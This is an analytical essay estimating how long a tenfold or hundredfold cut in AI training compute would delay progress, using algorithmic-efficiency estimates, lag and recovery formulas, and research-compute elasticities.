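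If a government bans training runs above some amount of compute, the rate of catch-up progress determines how soon a developer can match a banned model while staying below the limit. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers such a ban and cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for this rate. A tenth of the original compute would then be enough after 25 months at the slowest rate and after less than seven months at the fastest. Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well to hold AI back for more than a few months.

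The delay from a tenfold cut in compute depends on both the catch-up rate and the rate of frontier progress. During the cut, developers try to match the best existing model with a tenth of the compute, and they can use that model as a teacher, so their recovery time depends partly on the catch-up rate. Without the cut, they would have had no better model to copy, so their progress would have depended on the frontier rate. Using the sixtyfold rate for both would greatly overstate how fast AI would have progressed without the cut.

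### Better data, distillation and missing compute

Ho himself doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold gain every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the gain between them would be about a millionfold, and their designs don't seem different enough to explain that. This is one reason Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from data, which now include text that other AI models wrote for training. Some of the rest may come from older improvements that save more compute in larger training runs.

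Distillation complicates the measurement because researchers usually count only the small model's training compute and leave out the compute used to train its teacher model. The resulting efficiency gain is weak evidence of how quickly someone could build the first model of a new generation.

In the benchmark study, the main estimate was sixfold without distilled models and fell to about fivefold with them, although one would expect including them to raise it. But developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, so Ho and colleagues could not be sure they had removed all the distilled ones.

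Post-training is another source of error. After pre-training, developers improve a model further, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematical problems. Estimates that use only pre-training performance, such as the threefold one from 2024, leave out these gains and so understate total progress. Benchmark scores include the gains, but the compute figures usually leave out much of the compute used in post-training. A model with heavy post-training then appears to reach its score with less compute than it used, which makes estimates based on benchmarks too high.

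There is little direct evidence on how large these gains are. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought a gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. That may have been a one-time gain rather than a yearly rate. Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for post-training, without explaining it. Multiplying this by the older threefold rate for pre-training would give ninefold, close to Ho's tenfold, but this is hardly independent confirmation because the basis for Anthropic's figure is unknown.

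Developers might also tune their models to well-known benchmarks without making them much better at anything else. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading laboratories report results on with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning probably inflates the estimates a little, but this test provides no evidence that it explains most of the measured gain.

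### Differences between laboratories

Another problem with the 2024 formula is that its rates n and d depend only on time, so it treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that software quality plainly differs between laboratories, and that these differences can distort the result because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are.

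The distortion could go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole gain to data and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If instead a laboratory with excellent methods can beat its competitors without much data, while weaker laboratories use huge amounts to keep up, more data seems to help very little, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

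Whitfill tested this on simulated models, with dataset sizes and dates taken from the 2024 study. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45 percent a year. The fit gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warned that the exact size of the errors depends on how much he let laboratories differ.

He also had reason to suspect that the estimated rate of progress was too high. In the formula, β describes how much additional data helps. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of around 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is the effect of time divided by β, so if β is about nine times too low, the rate is about nine times too high. This correction applies to the exponential rate, since dividing the yearly growth factor by nine would leave efficiency at a third of its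 old level after a year, as if methods were getting worse. If the whole estimate is roughly corrected this way, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and algorithmic efficiency would grow by only about 12 percent a year.

Whitfill called the ninefold figure a first pass because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data. Ho nevertheless accepted in his later review for Epoch AI that the objection is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

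The 2025 benchmark study avoids part of the problem by giving every model its own value of b and estimating each k from models with the same recipe, but its main estimate of k rests on only twelve models. Ho and colleagues also estimated k from all models with known compute, which gave a gain of only 2.7-fold a year. A simple regression on compute and date gave a twentyfold gain from nearly the same data, so the estimate changes by a factor of seven depending on the method.

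More data of the same kind may not settle the question, because the largest runs and the best methods tend to appear at the same time. Whitfill suggested experiments in which researchers choose how much compute each method gets. Ho and Whitfill have since argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

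For now, comparing two models gives some idea of how slow progress could have been. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Epoch AI calculates from MMLU scores that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. Even at twofold a year, efficiency would grow 32-fold over five years, while at 12 percent a year it would less than double. Some of the gain could come from training data that resemble the exam, or from a larger model used as a teacher. Even so, twofold a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, is a more believable lower limit than 12 percent.

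## Years of progress in one order of magnitude

A tenfold cut in training compute removes one order of magnitude of effective compute. How much time that is worth depends on how fast effective compute had been growing before the cut:

lag in years = 1 / (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

Here c is the factor by which training compute grows each year, and a is the same for algorithmic efficiency. The formula gives the lag behind trend on the first day of the cut. For a cut of another size, the 1 becomes the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which compute is cut. A 99 percent cut is hundredfold, so the 1 becomes 2 and the lag doubles, whatever the growth rates. For the developer in the earlier example that limited its loss to a factor of 3.3, the 1 becomes 0.52 and the lag is about half as long.

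### A worked case

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The fivefold rate is fairly solid. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives it for leading language models since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the 90 percent interval at four- to sixfold. Using fourfold or sixfold growth instead changes the answer by less than a month.

The threefold rate is closer to a convention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with estimates between threefold and fourfold, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The two works agree less than it seems because both draw on the threefold pre-training estimate from 2024 and on a study of how fast the price of running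 models, rather than the compute needed to train them, has fallen. Ho's own guess is tenfold, so threefold is a reference case towards the slow end.

With these rates, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the sum is short:

log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 3 = 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude a year

1 / 1.18 = 0.85 years

A tenfold cut is therefore equivalent to losing about 10 months of progress. Ten months before the cut, the largest runs used about a quarter as much compute and methods were about 2.5 times less efficient, so effective compute was a tenth as large. A developer that loses nine tenths of its training compute has the same effective compute as the leader had ten months earlier, with much less training compute but better methods.

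Redwood Research, an AI safety group, arrives at nearly the same total from different growth rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency. Its *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the growth of effective compute at about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. In its *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), compute grows 3.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 4.5-fold, which multiplies to about 16. The 3.5 is a forecast, lower than the historical rate partly because developers can't keep making their training runs longer. The 4.5 is, by the post's own account, eyeballed from recent gains. The lag is still 10 months, because on the first day it depends only on the product of the two rates.

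Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a rounder figure of tenfold a year, so one order of magnitude equals one year of progress. They guess that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude once AI does all AI research, and convert this to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. By the same conversion, a tenfold cut in training compute would mean losing one year of progress.

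### Slower and faster trends

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year | Lag on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.2× | 11× | 1.04 | 11.5 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 1.18 | 10 months |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 1.48 | 8 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50× | 1.70 | 7 months |
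| 5× | 60× | 300× | 2.48 | 5 months |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 0.78 | 15 months |

Faster progress makes the lag shorter because the cut takes away the same factor of ten in every row, and a faster field took less time to gain it. The cut sends the field back five months if its last factor of ten took five months to gain, and fifteen months if it took fifteen.

The lag is not very sensitive to algorithmic efficiency. The yearly efficiency gain is twenty times larger in the sixtyfold row than in the threefold row, but the lag is only half as short, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain and compute growth adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year in both rows. If methods had not improved at all, fivefold yearly compute growth alone would limit the lag to 17 months.

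The lowest efficiency figure, 2.23-fold a year, is Epoch AI's calculation for runs of 10^23 FLOP. It is based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old and new model designs and compared how much compute each needed. Their experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. It also omits post-training, and is probably too low for current models. The sixtyfold figure is MIRI's catch-up rate, so it is probably much too high for this purpose.

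The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues provides a check that doesn't require splitting progress into compute and methods. On their capability scale, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units (0.168 × ln 10), and the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A tenfold cut therefore delays progress by 0.39 / 0.55 years, or about 8 months, with a range of 7 to 10 months across that interval. This matches the sixfold row, as expected, since the sixfold estimate comes from the same data. The weakest input is again the estimated benefit of extra compute. The delay is 11 months with the value from Llama 2 and 5 months with the value from Llama 3.1.

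In the last row, compute growth has already slowed to twofold a year. That scenario is worth taking seriously because the largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of AI chips forever. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold compute growth and threefold efficiency growth, the lag would be 14 months. If spending on chips stopped rising and compute grew only about 1.5-fold a year as chips got cheaper, the lag would be 18 months.

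Only a cut made after the slowdown would have these longer lags. The first-day lag is the time the field took to gain its most recent factor of ten in compute, so forecasts for 2030 don't affect the first-day lag of a cut made in 2026. A cut in 2030 could therefore delay progress noticeably longer than an equal cut today.

### Recovery with a tenth of the compute

Recovery time is more sensitive to algorithmic efficiency. If training compute stays at a tenth of its level before the cut, better methods have to supply the whole missing factor of ten. At an unchanged pace of algorithmic progress, this takes

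recovery time in years = 1 / log₁₀ a

The formula no longer includes compute growth. With a 99 percent cut, the numerator is again 2, because methods then have to improve a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude.

| Efficiency growth a year | Recovery after a 90% cut | Recovery after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 35 months | 70 months |
| 3× | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 31 months |
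| 10× | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

(The second column is exactly twice the first before rounding.)

The two versions of 15-fold growth give the same first-day lag but different recovery times. Recovery takes 25 months with threefold efficiency growth and 18 months with Redwood's 4.5-fold growth. A cut in chips holds developers back less when more of past progress came from methods rather than chips.

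Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the recovery time much more than the first-day lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly growth of fivefold for training compute and two- to sixfold for algorithmic efficiency. At those rates, the first-day lag is 8 to 12 months, while recovery takes 15 to 40 months. Tadepalli's wider range for algorithmic efficiency, 1.5- to 7.5-fold, gives a recovery time of just over one year to more than five.

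Buterin proposed a cut lasting one to two years. Whether anyone could train a better model before it ended depends on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grows threefold a year, nobody could do so during a tenfold cut, even one lasting two years. At sixfold a year, developers would pass the old best model after 15 months. A one-year cut would end before then, but a two-year cut would leave nine months in which they could train better models. After a 99 percent cut, even tenfold yearly growth would only return developers to the old level as a two-year cut ended.

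Recovery could be quicker if developers learn from the old model. At twentyfold a year, the rate MIRI expected for catch-up progress, making up for a tenfold cut takes about 9 months. Developers might then slow down after catching up, since the old model would be less help in surpassing it.

Between the first day and recovery, the lag grows steadily:

lag after t years = first-day lag + t × log₁₀ c / (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

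The fraction is the share of past progress that came from compute. In the worked case it is 0.59, so each month the cut lasts adds a little more than half a month of lag. The lag grows from 10 months at the start to 17 after one year and 24 after two. With tenfold efficiency growth, the lag starts at 7 months and reaches 17 after two years if progress without the cut would have continued at its old rate.

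### Which way the errors run

All these figures assume that both trends continue as before, that methods improve just as fast with fewer chips, and that losing compute has the same effect as moving back along the trend.

The first assumption is less restrictive than it looks for the compute trend. Until developers recover, their new models are weaker than the best one from before the cut, so the matching point on the trend is in the past. How compute would have grown without the cut therefore affects the lag only after recovery. If that growth would have slowed anyway, the formula overstates the lag after recovery, because compute without the cut would have been less far ahead.

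Assuming an unchanged efficiency trend is a stronger assumption, because efficiency could improve faster or slower than it has so far. If AI systems take over more of the research, methods could improve faster, and recovery would come sooner than the table shows. Tadepalli simulated research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which is much of what a cut would remove.

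Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gain from algorithmic progress, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer at 2023 levels of compute. If a few large discoveries drive the average, many one- or two-year periods will contain none, and recovery would then take longer than the average rate implies.

The assumption that methods improve equally fast with fewer chips probably makes recovery look too quick, because researchers use compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the long-run pace of algorithmic progress as proportional to the growth of experiment compute. But the evidence is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued the compute used to develop past innovations and concluded that compute caps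 alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The lag on the first day of the cut is the same either way, because developers still have all the methods they had the day before.

Treating the cut as a step back along the trend is inaccurate from the first day, because some methods help large runs more than small ones. In an extreme case from the Gundlach study, ten years of algorithmic progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies. A tenfold cut is a far smaller drop in scale, but developers would still lose part of the benefit of their newer methods, so both the lag and the recovery time would be longer than the tables show.

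It is hard to say how much longer. By Tadepalli's reading of the same study, gains that don't depend on scale were only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a tenfold improvement would take around 25 years, which is far too pessimistic as a forecast of recovery because it leaves out better data and post-training and assumes that nobody finds another method as useful as the transformer. Still, the estimate shows that a threefold gain measured while training runs were growing rapidly doesn't guarantee a threefold gain when they stop growing.

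Other errors make the simple figures overstate the delay. Developers can learn from models that are still available after the cut. Redwood Research points out that they can also pay people to build training tasks, and that this data accumulates with spending, much as chips do. A company that can't use most of its chips might well spend more on data. Redwood also suspects that AI progress slows only two or three years after compute growth does. But that guess is about a gradual slowdown, and suddenly losing 90% of compute would leave developers much less time to adjust.

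## How a compute cut slows algorithmic progress

If efficiency triples each year, recovery from the cut takes 25 months, but only if researchers keep improving their methods as fast as before. The cut could slow them in two ways. Part of the past efficiency gain came from training runs growing larger, and that part would stop when the growth stopped. Researchers would also have less compute to try out ideas.

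### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs (the older design) of similar sizes on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. To reach the higher of two loss levels, the transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach the lower level, the transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM needed 29 times as much.

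The gains from smaller improvements hardly changed with scale. The researchers took a modern transformer and undid four refinements made since 2017, such as a newer way of encoding word positions. The stripped-down version needed only 1.33 times as much compute to perform as well. Multiplying the gains from separate tests gives 3.55, so the refinements' benefits seem to overlap.

To apply their results to real models, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines from runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP to 10^22, roughly the size of notable models in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. With smaller refinements included, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold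 gain over the same years, or 2.8-fold a year. Better data, or smaller inventions that the experiments left out, could explain the 6.5-fold gap.

The extrapolation is also sensitive to the difference between the slopes of the two lines. If that difference were 25 percent smaller, the total would be 485-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. If it were 25 percent larger, the total would be 35,860-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. Better tuning might also narrow the gap, since hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up LSTMs. The direction of the effect seems much more certain than its size at 10^22 FLOP.

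### Why the units matter

The fitted lines can make the same cut look like two different cuts. Part of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. An LSTM that matches a transformer trained with C therefore needs compute proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

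If a developer makes its transformer run ten times smaller, the LSTM run that would match it becomes 10^1.39, or about 24, times smaller. The tenfold cut in transformer compute therefore lowers quality as much as a roughly 24-fold cut in LSTM compute would.

The calculated lag will be wrong if the cut and the growth rate are in different units. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve. In transformer units, the field gains 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and the cut removes 1, so the first-day lag is 17 months. In LSTM units, the field gains 0.97 a year and the cut removes 1.39, which is again 17 months. Dividing the cut in transformer units (1) by the growth rate in LSTM units (0.97) wrongly gives 12 months.

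The mistake is worse for recovery time. Measured in LSTM units, efficiency in this imaginary field rises 1.9-fold a year because larger runs get more out of the transformer, although nobody has invented anything. At that rate, the recovery formula gives 3.7 years, but the developer would never recover, because its runs have stopped growing and its methods aren't improving. In a realistic example from Gundlach and colleagues, transformers with a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token, improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

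Some of the efficiency growth measured in real models is probably of this kind. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much, using an earlier version of the Gundlach study with slightly different figures. It finds that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they did, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have grown 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, and this slower rate would double the recovery time from 22 to 44 months.

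Even 44 months might be too short, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, which a developer can adopt only once. But 10^18 FLOP is very little compute. A tenth of a current frontier run is still far above the scale at which the transformer overtook the LSTM, so developers would keep most of the transformer's advantage after the cut.

The first-day lag should change less. It depends on which methods developers adopted in roughly the last year and how much of their benefit is lost when runs shrink tenfold. That loss is poorly known for individual methods. For mixture of experts, Gundlach and colleagues count a twofold gain at every scale, while Forethought cites estimates of sevenfold for runs of 10^22 FLOP from one study and twentyfold for runs of 10^20 FLOP from another. In both studies, the gain grows with the size of the run.

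Some methods work better in small training runs. According to a paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor training data helps at low compute but becomes harmful when compute is high enough. Developers might benefit more from such methods after a compute cut.

### Known methods and undiscovered ones

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts past algorithmic improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help little or even hurt performance at low compute but help a lot at high compute. The paper puts the transformer and mixture of experts in the compute-dependent group.

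The researchers tested some of the methods on GPT-2-style models at two small scales. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. For the transformer, they relied on the original 2017 translation results, where it matched older designs with 20 to 50 times less compute. Many of the classifications also come from reading the literature, and tests at two small scales can't show what happens at the frontier.

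Josephson (2025), one member of the team, estimated in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that perhaps 99 percent of all historical gains depended on compute. There is no obvious way to take a percentage of gains that multiply. On a logarithmic scale, a 3.5-fold gain is about an eighth of the 22,000-fold total from the 2024 estimate. That would leave about 88 percent for everything else, the same share that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent improvements. The match is partly luck, since one of the three improvements behind the 3.5-fold gain mainly saves time rather than operations.

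After a compute cut, developers could still use the transformer, but they would find it harder to discover the next improvement of that size. An idea that helps only in large training runs can look useless in a small test, and researchers with few chips may drop it. Forethought suggests treating each scale as having its own pool of possible improvements, which developers can search only once they have enough compute. In this model, a tenfold cut would return developers to a pool they had already searched.

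If each scale of compute has its own algorithmic improvements, the past rate of progress is weaker evidence of what researchers would find at any particular scale. Forethought accepts that this could raise or lower an estimate of progress at constant compute.

### What small budgets allow

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, covers 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the models trained in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. Training the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they ran faster.

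Barnett then estimated that about half of these papers would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

In Barnett's table, a limit of 10^23 FLOP would have allowed 29 of the 36 improvements, 10^22 would have allowed 24, and 10^21 would have allowed 18, so each tenfold tightening removes five or six. If the pace of research were proportional to the number of improvements allowed, the elasticity would be around 0.1, and a tenfold cut would slow progress by only about a fifth.

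Of the eight improvements from 2024, seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP and the other took less than 10^22. Among improvements that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP. However, researchers may have used so much compute partly because they had it, so the trend doesn't show that they needed it.

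A large developer could still run any of these experiments after a tenfold cut. A tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 is about 174,000 H100-equivalents, which at 30 percent utilisation would perform 10^24 operations in a little over five hours. Barnett's limits concern whether a developer can run such an experiment at all, whereas a tenfold cut would mainly reduce how many it can run.

The number of experiments matters because most fail, and Barnett's figures leave out unpublished failures. They also leave out much of the later work to check that an improvement still helps in a large model, and everything that closed laboratories and post-training researchers discovered. The catalogue is therefore better evidence that algorithmic progress would continue after a cut than that it would continue at the same pace.

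### How strongly research responds to compute

Nobody has tested what happens when a laboratory loses most of its chips, so estimates of the slowdown rely largely on researchers' opinions. Modellers usually assume a fixed elasticity between experiment compute and the pace of algorithmic progress.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how fast AI systems will automate AI research and treats experiment compute as a bottleneck that tightens as coding gets easier. It uses an elasticity of about 0.4, based on a survey and interviews of AI researchers. An earlier survey, for the scenario *AI 2027*, implies about 0.43. Another common figure, 0.5, is simply a judgement that progress would run at about half speed with a fifth of the compute and the same human researchers.

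| Elasticity | Basis | Slowdown after a 90% cut | Slowdown after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | AI Futures Model, surveys and interviews | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 0.43 | *AI 2027* survey | 2.7× | 7.2× |
| 0.5 | Judgement | 3.2× | 10× |

The three figures are close, but they come from people who read each other's work and share much of the same experience. Someone who has worked with half as many chips as they wanted may have a good sense of how much that slows research, but a tenfold cut is much further from anything they have seen.

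The slowdown also depends on how the developer divides its remaining compute. In the earlier example, the developer protected its final training run and cut experiments from 45 units to 2.5. With an elasticity of 0.4, that slows algorithmic progress 3.2-fold, compared with 2.5-fold if experiments were cut tenfold. If the developer instead stopped serving customers and kept the old ratio between experiments and the final run, experiments would shrink only fivefold and progress would slow 1.9-fold.

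### Can researchers replace compute?

A fixed elasticity assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing compute with more thought, and that this works equally well however little compute they have. Economists use a more general formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α sets the weight of compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = 0, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is fixed at α. When ρ is below zero, scarce compute becomes a bottleneck, and each further halving of compute slows progress by a larger proportion than the last.

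Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to a different question, namely how much faster progress could get if AI systems supplied almost unlimited labour while compute stayed fixed. Studies of other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, unlimited labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. Forethought considers such low ceilings implausible and expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0.

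The same formula can estimate the effect of cutting compute tenfold while labour stays fixed. With equal weights on labour and compute, progress slows 3.2-fold at ρ = 0, 3.6-fold at −0.2, 4.1-fold at −0.4 and 5.9-fold at −1.2. The disagreement over ρ matters enormously for an intelligence explosion, where labour grows by many orders of magnitude, but it changes the estimated slowdown from a tenfold compute cut by less than a factor of two.

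The range would be wider if AI research were unlike other industries. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on AI developers to estimate how easily they can replace compute with labour. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so researchers could offset much of a cut. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, labour can hardly replace compute. Under this model, a tenfold cut could slow progress almost tenfold if experiments had to stay the same size as before the cut. The limited data on research compute and wages don't settle which model is right.

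Forethought argues against the second model by pointing out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to frontier size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. Josephson's answer to a similar objection from Tom Davidson is that the experiments laboratories call small have also grown. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s may be large enough to reveal an improvement that depends on scale.

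The Gundlach results further weaken Forethought's argument. If much of the measured progress came from scaling up the transformer, the trend could have stayed steady even as new discoveries slowed.

A cut also reduces how large an experiment must be to count as close to the frontier. Suppose a developer tests ideas in runs one hundredth the size of its largest run. If the cut shrinks both the largest run and the experiment budget tenfold, the developer can still run as many of these tests as before. But the tests would use smaller models, of a size the developer already knows well, and many of the easy improvements at that size have probably been found. A tenfold slowdown therefore seems too pessimistic for the typical case, but progress would still be slower than without the cut.

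### When AI systems do the research

A compute cut slows algorithmic progress more once AI systems do much of the research, because they run on the same chips as the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute and the compute that runs AI systems as separate inputs to algorithmic improvement. Human researchers can keep working at full strength after a cut, but when AI systems do the research, the cut reduces labour as well as experiments.

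A rough calculation starts with an elasticity of 0.5 for experiments and 0.5 for researcher speed. The cut leaves a tenth as many AI researchers, each as fast and clever as before. This slows progress less than making every researcher ten times slower, because parallel researchers duplicate effort and wait for one another. If that halves the labour elasticity to 0.25, the total elasticity is 0.75, and a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6. The *AI 2027* survey implies nearly the same total elasticity.

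This figure is for fully automated research. As long as people still do part of the work, the slowdown should be between 2.5- and 5.6-fold. A developer could reduce the slowdown a little by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, or the reverse, depending on which it needs more.

### Does scarcity redirect research?

The elasticities come from laboratories with plenty of compute. Barnett expects that if compute became scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for improvements that suit small models. The AI Futures Model also describes it as plausible that developers with abundant AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments, but it doesn't model this shift.

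The usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained under American export controls on advanced chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare its final training run, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, with that of the largest Llama 3.1 model, for which Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips. DeepSeek's model came about five months later and did as well or better, so DeepSeek appears to have made up for an elevenfold cut in compute in that time.

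DeepSeek's example is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the company's figures are accurate, which some people doubt. DeepSeek was catching up with a level others had already reached, and Meta had not used mixture of experts, so some of the saving was available before DeepSeek began. The most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 were also compute-dependent. According to Barnett's catalogue, the papers behind two of them, DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts and a cheaper form of attention, each used more than 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek had few chips by American standards, but it had enough for research that would have been impossible on a small compute budget.

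Progress in small models is a better test, because it shows what people achieve when the size of the run isn't growing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, an open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Cheaper chips account for about a factor of 6 in this 600-fold drop. The post divides the remaining 100-fold, as a guess, into 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from using the hardware more fully.

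A hundredfold gain in seven years is 1.9-fold a year, or three and a half years for each factor of ten. Without the better use of hardware, which doesn't reduce the number of operations, the gain is 1.7-fold a year, or almost four and a half years for each factor of ten. The breakdown of the gain is a guess by someone who claims no expertise in training language models, but the total is hard to dispute.

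The same work might yield more or less during a cut. The people who built nanochat could borrow methods and data from laboratories with far more compute, and after a worldwide cut there would be fewer new ones to borrow. But most of the best-funded researchers spent those seven years on large models. If they all switched to small ones, progress on small models could well be faster than 1.9-fold a year. Shifting research to small models therefore seems likely to offset part of the slowdown, but there is little evidence that it would restore the old pace.

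### Recovery time with slower research

A slowdown in algorithmic progress multiplies the recovery time by the same factor. At threefold yearly growth, efficiency gains 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. Slow that 2.5-fold and only 0.19 remain, which is a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Making up for a tenfold cut then takes

1 / 0.19 = 5.3 years

instead of 25 months. The table gives the result for other rates.

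| Efficiency growth before the cut | No slowdown | 2.5× slower | 3.2× slower | 5.6× slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 5.3 years | 6.6 years | 11.8 years |
| 6× a year | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 10× a year | 1.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |

Even with the mildest slowdown in the table and tenfold yearly growth, no developer would pass its old best model before a two-year cut ended. The lag behind trend also grows faster, reaching 30 months after two years in the earlier worked case instead of 24.

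Developers could still recover within two years by learning from the old model. At the twentyfold catch-up rate that MIRI expected, a 2.5-fold slowdown would lengthen the recovery from 9 months to 23. Copying an existing model may also take fewer experiments than inventing a better method, which would make the slowdown smaller.

The slowdown factors apply to the start of the cut. Past efficiency gains came while experiment compute was rising every year. If compute stays flat, progress may keep slowing as the easier ideas run out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and other full simulations let the pace of progress change over time. The table holds that pace constant, so its longer recovery times are probably too short.

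Correcting the table again for the full effect of scale would be a mistake. The researchers who estimated the elasticity presumably considered that small experiments can mislead, so their figures already include some of this effect. Applying a 2.5-fold slowdown to the 1.9-fold yearly gain at fixed scale would give a recovery time of about nine years, but would probably count part of the effect twice.

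## Models of AI development with less compute

In full models of AI development, the pace of algorithmic progress changes as compute changes and as better methods get harder to find. Estimates of the delay from these models range from a little over a year to several decades, largely because some simulate losing most of the compute and others simulate only a halt in its growth.

### Time horizon and compute

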